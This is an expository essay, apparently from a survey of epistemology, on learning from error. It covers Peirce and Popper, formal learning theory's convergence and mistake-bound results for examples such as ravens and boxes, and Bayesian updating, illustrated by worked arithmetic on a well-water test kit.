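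Peirce's guarantee holds only for people who persist, so he treated anything that stops inquiry as the worst offence in reasoning. In a manuscript of about 1899 he laid down the rule "Do not block the way of inquiry" and described four ways of breaking it. The first is to assert something with absolute certainty. The second is to declare that something can never be known, as Comte did about the composition of the stars. The third is to call some fact basic and inexplicable, although a conclusion like this could be justified only by explaining something, which it fails to do. The fourth is to suppose that a law has reached its perfect form. Peirce's example was the astronomer Laplace, who Peirce said had denied that stones fall from the sky. Peirce still saw no sin against logic in trying any theory, however bold, as long as whoever adopts it keeps investigating.

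### Popper's conjectures and refutations

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science from Vienna, agreed that we learn by correcting mistakes, but denied that evidence ever supports a theory. His argument starts from the logical point that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Popper concluded that scientists should propose bold theories, which rule out many possible observations, and then try hard to refute them.

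Popper admired Arthur Eddington's observations of a solar eclipse in 1919. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's mechanics gave different predictions of how far starlight would shift in passing the sun, so at least one of them had to fail. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he held that passing such a test, like any other evidence, gives us no grounds for believing a theory true, or even likely to be true. In his view, a theory we adopt might be true, but we could never know that it is.

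Refuting a theory is also less simple than the swan example suggests. Scientists usually need other assumptions to derive a prediction, for example about their instruments, and if the prediction fails, any of these may be wrong instead of the theory. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Popper approved of this supposition because it led to a new prediction that could have failed. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune where the calculations had placed it. Popper objected to rescuing a theory with assumptions that lead to no new tests. He also granted that an observation that seems to refute a theory may be mistaken, as may any check on it, so refutations are fallible too.

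The standard objection to Popper is that people need theories to make predictions, and he gave them no reason to choose one unrefuted theory over another. *Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981) introduces the objection with a story about a physicist who won a bet with a stewardess that a helium balloon would move forwards when their plane accelerated. To bet sensibly, he needed a reason to expect his theory about balloons to succeed. Popper's method excludes refuted theories, but infinitely many others remain, and they make conflicting predictions. For example, past observations fit both the theory that balloons always move forwards and the theory that they move forwards until today and backwards from now on.

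Popper advised preferring the best "corroborated" theory, meaning the one that has best stood up to severe testing. But he insisted that corroboration only reports past performance and has no implications for the future. Salmon asks why anyone should then rely on a well-corroborated theory. John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, replied that someone who has to act should choose the better-corroborated theory because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon points out that she could instead toss a coin or choose the theory with fewer letters in it. Watkins must mean that she has no other *rational* basis for choosing, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he needed to prove.

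Popper answered that relying on science is not irrational, because no method is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon replied that if all methods are equally baseless, someone could defend relying on fortune cookies in the same words.

Salmon's objection succeeds. If surviving severe tests gives us no reason to expect a theory to do well next time, an engineer has no reason to prefer the best-tested theory of how bridges bear loads. If it does, evidence supports theories after all. Someone who values bold conjectures and hard tests can accept that evidence supports theories, and Mayo holds that Peirce did. On her reading, he cared less about refuting theories than about what scientists can conclude when a theory passes a test.

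But severe testing does not fully answer Salmon either. No test so far could have revealed that balloons will behave differently from tomorrow, so the claim that they will behave the same has never passed a severe test against that rival. Another approach is to ask which methods are sure to reach the truth in the end, and what errors people risk by using them, rather than whether the next prediction is likely to be right. For some simple problems, mathematicians and philosophers have exact answers.

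### Why learning requires a risk of error

In Lin's main example, an ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black. She observes ravens one at a time, and after each one she may answer "yes" or "no" or give no answer. She assumes that if some ravens are not black, she would eventually see one if she kept looking. A possible world here is a complete sequence of ravens that she might observe. Her method is the rule that determines her response after each possible series of observations.

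Lin defines three standards that her method might meet.

*Uniform convergence* means that there is a number *n* such that, in every possible world, the inquirer gives the true answer after *n* or more observations.

*Pointwise convergence.* In every possible world, there is a number *n* such that she gives the true answer after *n* observations and after any larger number.

*Stability.* In every possible world, once she has given the true answer, she never gives it up, however many more ravens she observes.

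Pointwise convergence guarantees only that some number of ravens is enough, and that number may differ from world to world. If convergence were uniform, she could name a sufficient number in advance.

No method achieves uniform convergence here. Suppose someone proposes that 500 ravens are enough. In one possible world all ravens are black, and in another the first 500 are black and the next is white. After 500 ravens the ornithologist has the same evidence in both worlds, so she gives the same answer or none, and fails to give the true answer in at least one of them. The same argument works for any other number.

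The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a bold method that achieves pointwise convergence on whether all ravens are black. An ornithologist using it answers "yes" once the first raven turns out to be black, and switches permanently to "no" if she sees one that is not. She is right from the first raven onwards if all ravens are black, and otherwise from the first exception she sees.

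A short proof shows that she cannot succeed without risking a false answer. Suppose that a method leads her to answer "yes" in the world where all ravens are black. She first does so after some finite number *n* of black ravens. In another possible world, the first *n* ravens are black and the next is white. Her evidence after *n* ravens is the same there, so she again answers "yes", which is false in that world. Any method that can reach the truth where all ravens are black therefore leads to a false answer in some other possible world.

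An ornithologist who has seen only black ravens could be wrong whether she answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether all ravens are black. To avoid any risk of error, she must give no answer for as long as every raven she sees is black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the skeptical method. If she sees a white raven, she will correctly answer "no", but if all ravens are black, she will never answer her question.

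The proof shows that, to learn some truths, people have to use a method that could have led them to a mistake, even if it never does. If all ravens are in fact black, the bold ornithologist never makes a mistake, but no method that reaches this truth would also have protected her from error whatever the ravens were like. The proof therefore does not support the popular saying that people have to make mistakes in order to learn.

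The proof shows what the sceptic gives up to avoid error, but it does not refute her. She is right that the next raven might be white, and someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one can accept the proof and stay silent. William James, who contrasted the aims of believing truth and avoiding error, would have recognised her choice.

### Having the truth without being certain of it

Mark Gold, who was studying how people acquire languages, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam independently worked out a standard of success that allows for this kind of risk. As *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) presents it, a person identifies the correct hypothesis in the limit if, whichever of the possible worlds is actual, she reaches a stage after which she always gives the correct hypothesis. Before then she may change her answer any finite number of times. A stricter standard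 would allow her only a single answer, given after her evidence had ruled out every alternative.

The bold ornithologist identifies the truth about ravens in the limit but cannot meet the stricter standard. She can be certain that her method will lead her to the right answer, but not that her current answer is right, even if she has held it since the first raven and will never need to change it. As James put it, "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth.

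Which standard a person can meet depends on how her evidence bears on the hypotheses. Some hypotheses, such as "some raven is not black", are verifiable, meaning that if they are true, she will eventually observe something that proves them. Others, such as "all ravens are black", are refutable, meaning that if they are false, she will eventually observe something that disproves them. Popper's method works well for refutable hypotheses, because she can keep one until she finds a counterexample.

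Inquiry by making and correcting errors can fail when hypotheses are neither verifiable nor refutable. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of swans refutes either hypothesis. If she starts by believing the first and sees only black swans from then on, she can count each one as another exception and never give up her false belief.

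She can still identify the truth in the limit if she is willing to drop a hypothesis she has not refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests switching whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far have the other colour. If nearly all swans are black, she will eventually run out of white ones, and the share of black swans will climb above 70 per cent and stay there. She may have switched back and forth before that, each time giving up a belief that still fitted all her evidence.

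Refutation still plays a part in this problem. "Nearly all swans are white" means that at most one swan is black, or at most two, or at most three, and so on, and someone could refute each of these claims separately. A general theorem states that people can identify the truth in the limit exactly when they can break every hypothesis down like this into a possibly infinite list of refutable claims. Popper was therefore right that refutation matters to inquiry, but inquirers need not be able to refute the hypothesis that interests them.

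For some questions, no method is guaranteed to settle on the true answer, even in the limit. Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether she will keep meeting white ravens forever or meet only finitely many, and she rules nothing out. An opponent who knows her method could choose the birds, showing her a white raven whenever her current answer is "finitely many" and a black one otherwise. If she gives that answer infinitely often, she sees infinitely many white ravens, so she keeps returning to a false answer. If she eventually stops giving it, she sees only finitely many white ravens and has abandoned the true answer. Peirce's "must" therefore does not hold for questions like this one, however long anyone persists.

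### Counting the errors

Someone who identifies the truth in the limit may make any finite number of errors first, but in some problems she can calculate in advance the most errors she could make.

Suppose that one of 1,024 known rules determines whether each item in a series is good or bad. A guesser sees the items one at a time, predicts whatever most of the rules she hasn't crossed out predict, and then learns the answer. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong too, and she crosses out the ones that were. After one error at most 512 rules are left, after two at most 256, and after ten at most one. She never crosses out the true rule, so the last one left must be true, and she makes at most ten errors however many items she sees.

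For some sets of 1,024 rules, nobody can be sure of making fewer than ten errors. Suppose the rules are all the ways of sorting ten items into good and bad. An opponent shows the guesser each item in turn and always gives the answer she did not predict. She makes ten errors, yet his answers are consistent because one of the rules fits any series of answers he gives. The argument assumes that her method is deterministic, meaning that her observations fix each of her predictions. If she tossed a fair coin each time, the opponent could not foresee her guesses, and she would make five errors on average.

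In other problems, a guesser makes few errors but would lose a lot by refusing to risk them. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 boxes holds a prize. Somebody opens the boxes one by one, and before each is opened, the guesser says whether it holds the prize. If she always says "empty", she makes exactly one error.

Now suppose that she must never be wrong but may say "I don't know". In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a model of learning with this requirement, called "knows what it knows". She has to say "I don't know" about each box until the prize turns up or only one box is left, because the next box might or might not hold the prize. If the prize is in the last box, she says this 999 times. Someone who always said "empty" would have been right all 999 times and wrong only about the last box.

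More generally, a guesser who must never be wrong says "I don't know" only when the remaining rules disagree, so she can cross out at least one rule each time she learns the answer. With 1,024 rules, she may have to say it up to 1,023 times, while a guesser who follows the majority makes at most ten errors. But if the 1,024 rules are all the ways of sorting ten items into two groups, the cautious guesser says "I don't know" only ten times, once for each item.

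The harm an error would do also matters. If the odd box held a bomb that would go off when someone wrongly called it empty, saying "I don't know" 999 times would be well worth it. The arithmetic shows how many answers a person must give up to never be wrong, but not whether doing so is worthwhile.

### When the errors come to an end

If there are infinitely many possible rules, the guesser cannot rely on crossing out half of them, because infinitely many may remain. But she may be able to put the rules in a numbered list and predict with the first one that fits everything she has seen. Each error eliminates the rule she used. If the true rule is number 50, she makes at most 49 errors, although she does not know this limit in advance.

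Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, proves exactly when some method guarantees only finitely many errors, whichever rule is true and in whatever order the items arrive. If the guesser could number all the items, such a method exists exactly when she could also number all the rules she considers possible. She can't number the rules if she allows for every way of sorting an infinite list of items into good and bad, so no method can then guarantee that her errors will end. The opponent who contradicted her ten times can go on contradicting her forever, and some rule will fit all his answers.

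Lu's full theorem also covers collections of items too large to number. It concerns the finite records of observations that a guesser might have. Suppose that she has ranked all such records, including the smaller records contained in larger ones. From everything she has seen so far, she picks out the highest-ranked part and bases her predictions on it. The ranking has to meet two conditions:

- If two records disagree about an item, she must pick out different parts from them. Each part then goes with a single, consistent set of predictions.
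- Among the records that fit any one rule, there must be no endless climb, in which each record ranks higher than the one before.

Whenever she makes an error, the new observation forces her to pick out a part that ranks higher than the last one. The ranks cannot keep rising forever, so she makes only finitely many errors. Lu also proves the converse, that if any method guarantees finitely many errors, such a ranking exists. OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to formulating and proving the theorem, and Lu provides a version of the proof that a computer can check.

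For example, a guesser might face an endless row of boxes, only finitely many of which hold prizes. She picks out one part of her evidence, the list of boxes where she has found prizes, and predicts that every other box is empty. Each error adds a box to the list, so she makes only finitely many errors. Nobody can say in advance how many, because there could be any finite number of prizes. With the 1,024 rules, by contrast, one mistake bound covers every rule. Lu describes other problems in which even the true rule does not set a limit on errors, because their number also depends on the order in which the items arrive.

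Success in Lu's sense means only that, from some point on, all the guesser's predictions come true. She may still be wrong about items she never meets, and she may have no way to know that she has made her last error.

### What the guarantees depend on

People do not always have to risk error to learn. The proof about ravens works because no number of black ravens rules out a white one. When a finite amount of evidence will settle a question, an inquirer can wait for it and answer once. She can find out whether all the ravens in an aviary are black by looking at each one, and she can find a prize hidden in one of 1,000 boxes without guessing by opening at most 999. A risk of error is unavoidable only for someone who seeks truths that no finite evidence could establish, such as laws of nature, or who has to answer before enough evidence is available.

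The guarantees also depend on the truth being among the possibilities considered. If none of the 1,024 rules is correct, a guesser who follows the majority may cross out all of them, and the bound of ten errors no longer applies. Lu says that choosing which possibilities to consider is a separate commitment, which the theorem does not justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from psychology. Clark Glymour argued that some possible arrangements of the mind could not be told apart by any amount of evidence about what people with and without brain damage can do. Jeffrey Bub then showed that a reliable method exists if scientists accept certain restrictions on how the parts of the mind connect. If those restrictions are false, continuing to apply the method will not correct them.

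Peirce's argument has a serious limit. The Greek's method corrects errors about the tide by relying on things he does not doubt, so a mistake among those things, such as a mistaken observation, may go uncorrected. If the bold ornithologist mistakes a white dove for a raven in poor light, she will answer "no" from then on, however many black ravens she sees. To correct the error, she has to be willing to question the observation. Popper would have advised her to treat it as another hypothesis to test.

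### The long run and the short run

In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that long-run standards don't help people, who need to know what to believe in the short run. Lin thinks the objection applies to Peirce. Pointwise convergence is compatible with any behaviour for the first million observations, as long as the inquirer does better eventually.

Salmon had raised a similar difficulty for his teacher Hans Reichenbach, who defended induction on much the same grounds as Peirce. Schulte illustrates it with estimating the probability that a coin will land heads. Reichenbach recommended using the share of heads so far. Someone might instead declare the probability to be 1 for the first thousand tosses, however they land, and only then adopt Reichenbach's rule. She would arrive at the same answer in the end, so Reichenbach's argument gives her no reason to adopt his rule sooner.

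Lin replies that a person should aim at the highest standard she can achieve, and in the raven problem she can achieve stability as well as pointwise convergence. Together, the two restrict what she may answer now. Suppose that she answers "no" when she has seen only black ravens. If the ravens stay black, convergence requires her to switch to "yes" at some point. But a white raven could turn up after the switch. In that case "no" was true all along, so she had the truth and gave it up, which violates stability. Therefore someone who wants both convergence and stability must never answer "no" while all the ravens she has seen are black.

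Counting changes of mind gives the same result. The bold ornithologist changes her answer at most once. Someone who starts with "no" may have to switch to "yes" after seeing many black ravens, then back to "no" when a white one appears.

Physicists could have used the same idea to find some of their laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte studied a method for inferring conservation laws from observed reactions between elementary particles. The method is to adopt laws that permit all the observed reactions and forbid as many others as possible. If there are *n* known kinds of particle, anyone who follows it changes her mind at most *n* times. On present data, the method yields laws that make the same predictions as the conservation laws physicists have adopted.

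This reasoning also partly answers Salmon's question about which unrefuted theory to choose. Suppose that balloons either always move forwards, or do so until some particular day and move backwards from then on. Someone who predicts no change until she sees one will change her mind at most once, while someone who always expects the change tomorrow will never settle on the truth if no change comes. Schulte applies the same argument to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why people who have seen only green emeralds expect the next one to be green and not blue. But Schulte adds that with a different set of possibilities the argument can favour the stranger prediction. Even where it favours the ordinary one, it shows only that this is the efficient way to search for the truth, and not whether the physicist on the aeroplane was likely to win his bet, which is what he wanted to know.

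Lin's reply also leaves open when a person should answer. Someone could wait until they had seen a million ravens, answer "yes" if all were black, and still satisfy both convergence and stability. Schulte considers adding the aim of reaching the truth as early as possible. That rules out waiting and leaves only the bold method, on which one black raven is enough to conclude that all ravens are black, though most ornithologists would want more evidence before publishing.

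Neither requirement takes account of how much evidence the ornithologist has. Whether she has seen ten black ravens or ten thousand, she has the same guarantee that she will eventually find out if "yes" is false. But she would probably say that ten thousand ravens support her answer better than ten. To explain why, she could use Mayo's idea and ask how likely her search was to turn up a white raven if there were any, or she could give her answer a credence that rises as she sees more black ravens.

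## The view that belief comes in degrees and is updated by evidence

The ornithologist can use credences to express how much better ten thousand black ravens support her answer than ten do. Suppose she starts by giving credence one half to the claim that all ravens are black, and spreads the other half evenly over the lower proportions of black ravens. Under the usual rule for revising credences, her credence in the claim should be about 0.92 after ten black ravens and 0.9999 after ten thousand. She never has to declare the claim true, and a single white raven would reduce her credence in it to 0.

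Philosophers call people who hold this view Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two norms. A person's credences at any one time should obey the rules of probability, and she should change them by conditionalization. To conditionalize on new evidence, she reduces to 0 her credence in every possibility the evidence rules out. She then multiplies her other credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again, which keeps the ratios between them the same.

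### A test on a well

A woman has credence 0.90 that the water in her well is safe to drink. She owns a test kit that gives a favourable result with a chance of 0.8 if the water is safe and 0.2 if it is not. Before using it, she has these credences in the four possible combinations:

| | Favourable result | Adverse result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water safe | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Water unsafe | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
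| Total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

An adverse result rules out the favourable column and leaves 0.18 and 0.08. She divides both by their sum, 0.26, so her credence that the water is safe falls to about 0.69. A favourable result leaves 0.72 and 0.02, and her credence rises to about 0.97. Bayes's theorem gives the same answers. If H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence and P(H | E) is the credence in H given E, then

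P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

For the adverse result, this is 0.2 × 0.90 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

The calculation is easier with odds, which start at 9 to 1 in favour of safe water. Each favourable result multiplies her odds by four and each adverse result divides them by four, provided the kit's errors are independent from one test to the next. After one adverse result her odds are 9 to 4, so she should still think the water is probably safe. After two they are 9 to 16, a credence of 0.36, so she should think it probably isn't.

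Neither norm determines which credences she should start with. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting credences, or "priors", that obey the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, for example that people spread their credence evenly unless they have a reason not to. Some further requirement does seem necessary if people are to learn from experience. Someone can obey both norms while being certain that a separate toss of a fair coin decides each raven's colour. Even after seeing ten thousand black ravens, she will have credence one half that the next one is black.

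### Conservation of expected evidence

Before she uses the kit, the woman thinks it will probably make her more confident, since she gives a favourable result a chance of 0.74. But a favourable result would raise her credence only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.973, while an unfavourable one would lower it much more, to 0.692. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.90, the same as her original credence.

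The average of her possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her present credence. Multiplying each later credence by the chance of the result that would lead to it gives 0.72 and 0.18, the two entries in the top row of the table, which add up to 0.9. Bayesians sometimes call this conservation of expected evidence. If she expected the test to raise her credence on average, she would already have a reason to raise it and should do so before opening the kit.

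So she can't count evidence in only one direction. If she would blame the kit for any adverse result and stay at 0.90, a favourable result should not reassure her either. She can run the test to find out whether the water is safe, but not to become more confident that it is. A neighbour who knows that the water is safe can expect the test to raise her credence, to about 0.92 on average, because he has information that she lacks.

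Bas van Fraassen proposed a general version of this principle, under which a person's present credences should be a weighted average of the credences she might later have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Richard Pettigrew's proof that anyone who breaks the principle could have had other credences, now and later, that would have been more accurate in total whatever happened.

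The principle is plausible for changes in confidence that a person expects from learning, but not for every change. In an example by William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti in March 1989 expects that by the following March he will have forgotten what he ate. That expectation should not make him less confident that he is eating spaghetti now.

### What being wrong costs

One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square the difference between it and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The Brier score averages these squared errors. The woman's credence that the water is safe is 0.90, so her squared error is 0.01 if it is safe and 0.81 if it isn't. Her expected squared error before the test is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.090.

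The test will move her away from the truth one time in five, with a 0.18 chance that the water is safe but the result is adverse and a 0.02 chance that the water is unsafe but the result is favourable. If the water is safe and the result is adverse, her squared error rises from 0.010 to about 0.095. But across all four combinations of water safety and test result, her expected squared error falls from 0.090 to about 0.075.

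The improvement comes entirely from the case in which she started out wrong. If the water is unsafe, the test cuts her expected error from 0.81 to about 0.57. If the water is safe, the test on average makes her less accurate, raising her expected error from 0.010 to about 0.020, because she was already nearly right and had little to gain. She doesn't know which case she is in, but by her own credences, a one in ten chance of a large gain in accuracy outweighs a nine in ten chance of a small loss.

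The bold ornithologist took a similar risk to reach a truth she could not have reached safely. The woman with the well doesn't have to state a conclusion, but to let evidence improve her credences, she has to accept that it will sometimes mislead her.

### Why free evidence is worth having

The woman also has to decide whether to drink. Suppose avoiding the walk to another well is worth 1 to her and falling ill is a loss of 5. Drinking without a test has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, and walking has an expected utility of 0. If she tests the water first, then drinks after a favourable result and walks after an adverse one, her expected utility is 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.62. If falling ill were a loss of only 2, she would drink whatever the result, so the test would neither help nor harm her.

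The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. Evidence that costs nothing never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if some possible result would make another choice better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931. The proof relies on the fact that whatever the woman learns, she can still do what she would have done without learning it. She will choose something else only if it has a higher expected utility given the result, so her informed choice can't do worse when averaged over the possible results.

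Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006) gives a parallel argument about accuracy. It compares plans for responding to evidence and shows that a person maximizes her expected accuracy by planning to conditionalize. In the example, ignoring the result leaves the expected squared error at 0.090. Trusting the kit completely, by moving to 1 after a favourable result and 0 after an adverse one, gives 0.20, which is worse than not looking. Conditionalizing gives 0.075, and no other plan does as well. Since ignoring the evidence is one of the plans, she should expect looking to make her more accurate if there is any chance that what she sees will change her credence. Wayne Myrvold set out this accuracy version of Good's theorem in 2012.

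The result depends on the measure of accuracy. Greaves and Wallace assume a "strictly proper" measure, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, but the plain gap between credence and truth isn't. With a credence of 0.90, the woman expects a gap of 0.18, and she could reduce this to 0.10 by raising her credence to 1 without any new evidence.

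Their argument also assumes that she will learn for certain which one of a list of possible results has occurred, and nothing more. She could easily misjudge what she has learned. Suppose that someone selling the house runs the test twice and shows her a single favourable result if he gets one. If she conditionalizes on "one test was favourable", as though he had run only one, she will reach 0.97. But because he ran two, the chance that he would have a favourable result to show her was 0.96 if the water is safe and 0.36 if it isn't, so her credence should be 0.96. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that when the possible pieces of evidence do not form such a list, a person should plan to conditionalize on the fact that she received the evidence she did.

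Good's theorem also depends on certain conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three: the choice of act must not affect which state of the world is actual, the person must stick to her plans, and her credences must satisfy a technical condition called countable additivity, which matters for convergence too. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. Evidence can do harm when other people respond to it. For example, two farmers who know that one of their crops will fail, but not whose, may agree to share the harvest. If a forecaster tells them both beforehand whose crop will fail, the lucky one has no reason to agree. Both farmers might therefore prefer that the forecaster say nothing, even though the forecast is free.

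People who are more averse to risk than Good's theory allows may also do better not to look at new evidence. So may people whose credences are imprecise, covering a range instead of a single number. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers to say whether it "matches" a distant village. Heads matches a village with a school, and tails matches a village without one. The listener has no idea whether the village has a school, so her credence that it does covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Her credence in heads is exactly one half before she hears his answer, but afterwards it also covers the whole range, whichever answer he gives. If she judges bets by the worst case, she will then refuse a bet on heads at generous odds that she would have accepted before he answered.

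*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for someone who decides like this, but only if she cannot adopt a policy of ignoring it. The part of Good's argument that seems to hold most widely is that free information does no harm to someone who can ignore it, as long as having it changes nothing else.

### Credences of 0 and 1

If the woman had started with credence 1 that the water was safe, both entries in the "unsafe" row of her table would have been 0. An adverse result would have left her credence at 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. No number of adverse results could have changed this, because multiplying 0 by a common factor still gives 0.

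The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could change one's mind.

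Even a very small doubt leaves room for evidence to change a belief. Suppose the woman starts with only a one-in-a-million credence that the water is unsafe. Each adverse result divides her odds that it is safe by 4, so ten in a row divide them by 1,048,576, and her credence that it is safe drops just below one half. Someone who started with a credence of exactly 1 would still be at 1 after the same results. So a Bayesian can be extremely confident and still open to correction, but if she is completely certain, she needs some other way to change her mind, such as Levi's rules for giving up full beliefs.

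Nobody can follow Lindley's advice strictly when there are infinitely many possibilities. If someone spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1, she gives credence 0 to its being exactly fair, which doesn't seem incoherent. Some Bayesians would give it an infinitely small credence instead. Usually she doesn't need to, because she gives positive credence to every range of biases around one half and can become as confident as she likes that the true bias lies in a narrow one. But a credence of 0 matters when the hypothesis is a law. If the ornithologist had spread *all* of her credence evenly over the proportions of black ravens, she would have given credence 0 to the claim that all ravens are black. Seeing ten thousand black ravens would make her almost certain that the next one will be black, but her credence in the law would stay at 0.

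### When the evidence is uncertain

Conditionalization breaks Cromwell's rule, because it gives credence 1 to whatever a person learns. She can never lower that credence by conditionalizing again. This is awkward for a fallibilist, since observations can be mistaken too, as when the ornithologist took a white dove for a raven.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that there is often no claim that experience makes certain. If a Bayesian is someone who always updates by conditionalizing, he wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, then "I'm no Bayesian". He proposed a more general rule. Suppose that the woman's test strip turns blue for a favourable result and green for an adverse one, and she has to read it by candlelight. It looks green, and her credence that the result is adverse becomes 0.7. By Jeffrey's rule, she should weight the credences she would have had after each result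 by how likely she now thinks that result is:

0.7 × 0.692 + 0.3 × 0.973 ≈ 0.78.

If daylight later shows her plainly that the strip is green, she can move her credence to 0.69, and if it shows that the strip is blue, to 0.97. When the new credence in one of the results is 1, Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as conditionalization.

Jeffrey's rule has uses in science, where new information may come as revised probabilities rather than a definite observation. *AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics* (2025) connects the rule with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The rule assumes classical logic, in which the strip is either green or not green, never both. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) discusses versions for logics that drop this assumption.

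Jonathan Weisberg found a problem with Jeffrey's rule. Before the woman looks at the strip, learning that candlelight makes blue look green would not change her confidence about the result. After she has looked, it should make her less confident that the result was adverse, but the rule doesn't allow for this. It leaves her credences given each result unchanged, including her credence that the light is deceptive. That credence was the same for both results before she looked, so it is still the same afterwards, and information about the light remains irrelevant to the result.

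Jason Konek suggests that she can add a new claim, such as "the strip looked green to me", to those she has credences about, and update on it. Her update can then account for the light, in which a blue strip would look green. This seems the better way to handle the example. It makes her certain of how the strip looked, which is less risky than being certain of its colour, though a year later she may doubt even her memory of that. She must also judge, after the event, how likely the strip was to look that way. Jeffrey's rule requires a judgement too, since it doesn't determine whether her credence in an adverse result should be 0.7 or 0.6.

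### When the truth is not on the list

Bayesians divide credence among the possibilities they have thought of, so they face the difficulty that Lu and others raised for methods that eliminate hypotheses. Suppose the woman's kit is past its date and gives favourable and adverse results equally often, whatever the water is like, but she hasn't considered this possibility. Each result multiplies or divides her odds by four at random, and if she keeps testing, her credence will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. After 100 tests, one kind of result will typically outnumber the other by about eight. If there are eight more adverse results than favourable ones, she will give odds of more than 7,000 to 1 that the water is unsafe, even though the tests gave her no evidence about it.

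If she had given even one per cent credence to the kit being useless, a hundred results that split evenly would have left her practically certain that it was. But nobody can list every way a test might fail. She could instead notice that something is wrong without having a replacement theory, because a working kit would give about 80 or about 20 favourable results in 100, and almost never 50. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Shalizi defend this kind of checking, in which statisticians compare their models with the data and change the ones that fit badly. It is closer to Popper's testing than to conditionalization. They also quote a complaint about Bayesians who see no need to ask whether their methods converge to the truth, since they are "already rational".

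New theories raise the same difficulty. When a physics student first hears of general relativity, she should become less confident in Newton's theory, but she has observed nothing that rules out any possibility on her old list. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Abner Shimony and Wesley Salmon, is that a person should have credences only on the assumption that one of the theories she has considered is true. If she thought one old theory half as likely as another, she keeps that 1:2 ratio when she adds the new theory, making it 1:2:*x*. The proposal explains why her credence in the old theories drops, but it leaves the value of *x* up to her.

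Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that their version loses the usual guarantee that a person's credences will come to match the true hypothesis once she has included it, and offers an amended version that keeps a form of that guarantee. So Bayesians can make room for unforeseen theories, but they need more than conditionalization to do it, and the method they use affects whether they can expect to reach the truth.

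### How disagreement washes out

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by arguing that shared evidence brings different credences together in the long run. Suppose a neighbour starts with credence 0.10 that the woman's water is safe, while hers is 0.90. They run a working kit ten times together and get eight favourable results and two adverse ones. The adverse results cancel two of the favourable ones, so each of them multiplies their odds by four six times. Her credence rises to above 0.9999 and his to about 0.998. If he had started at 0, his credence would have stayed at 0.

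*Essays on Learning and Induction* states the general result that two Bayesians who give probability zero to the same events are certain that their credences will merge as they share more evidence. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) examines which particular sequences of observations make people's predictions merge when their priors are computable. If a sequence satisfies all the computable statistical laws that follow from one person's prior, her predictions will merge with those of everybody whose prior was close enough to hers. Agreement is therefore not automatic, and people who agree may still be wrong, as when both neighbours trust an expired kit and share its errors.

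### Whether Bayesians merely expect to succeed

Paul Lévy proved the best-known Bayesian convergence theorem in 1937. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, explains that it applies to someone who observes an endless series of outcomes and updates her credences by conditionalizing on each one. She must assign probability 1 to her credences converging to the truth about any claim that the whole series settles. She therefore can't also doubt that she will learn from experience, which rules out one kind of scepticism. But that probability is her own, and nothing outside her credences guarantees that they will converge to the truth.

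Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride) that the theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians. He applies his argument to the question the ornithologist could not settle earlier, whether she will meet only finitely many white ravens. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further run of birds would bring her credence in "finitely many" to one half or more, and another run would bring it below one half. The opponent who kept her changing her answer can then keep her credence moving back and forth across one half forever.

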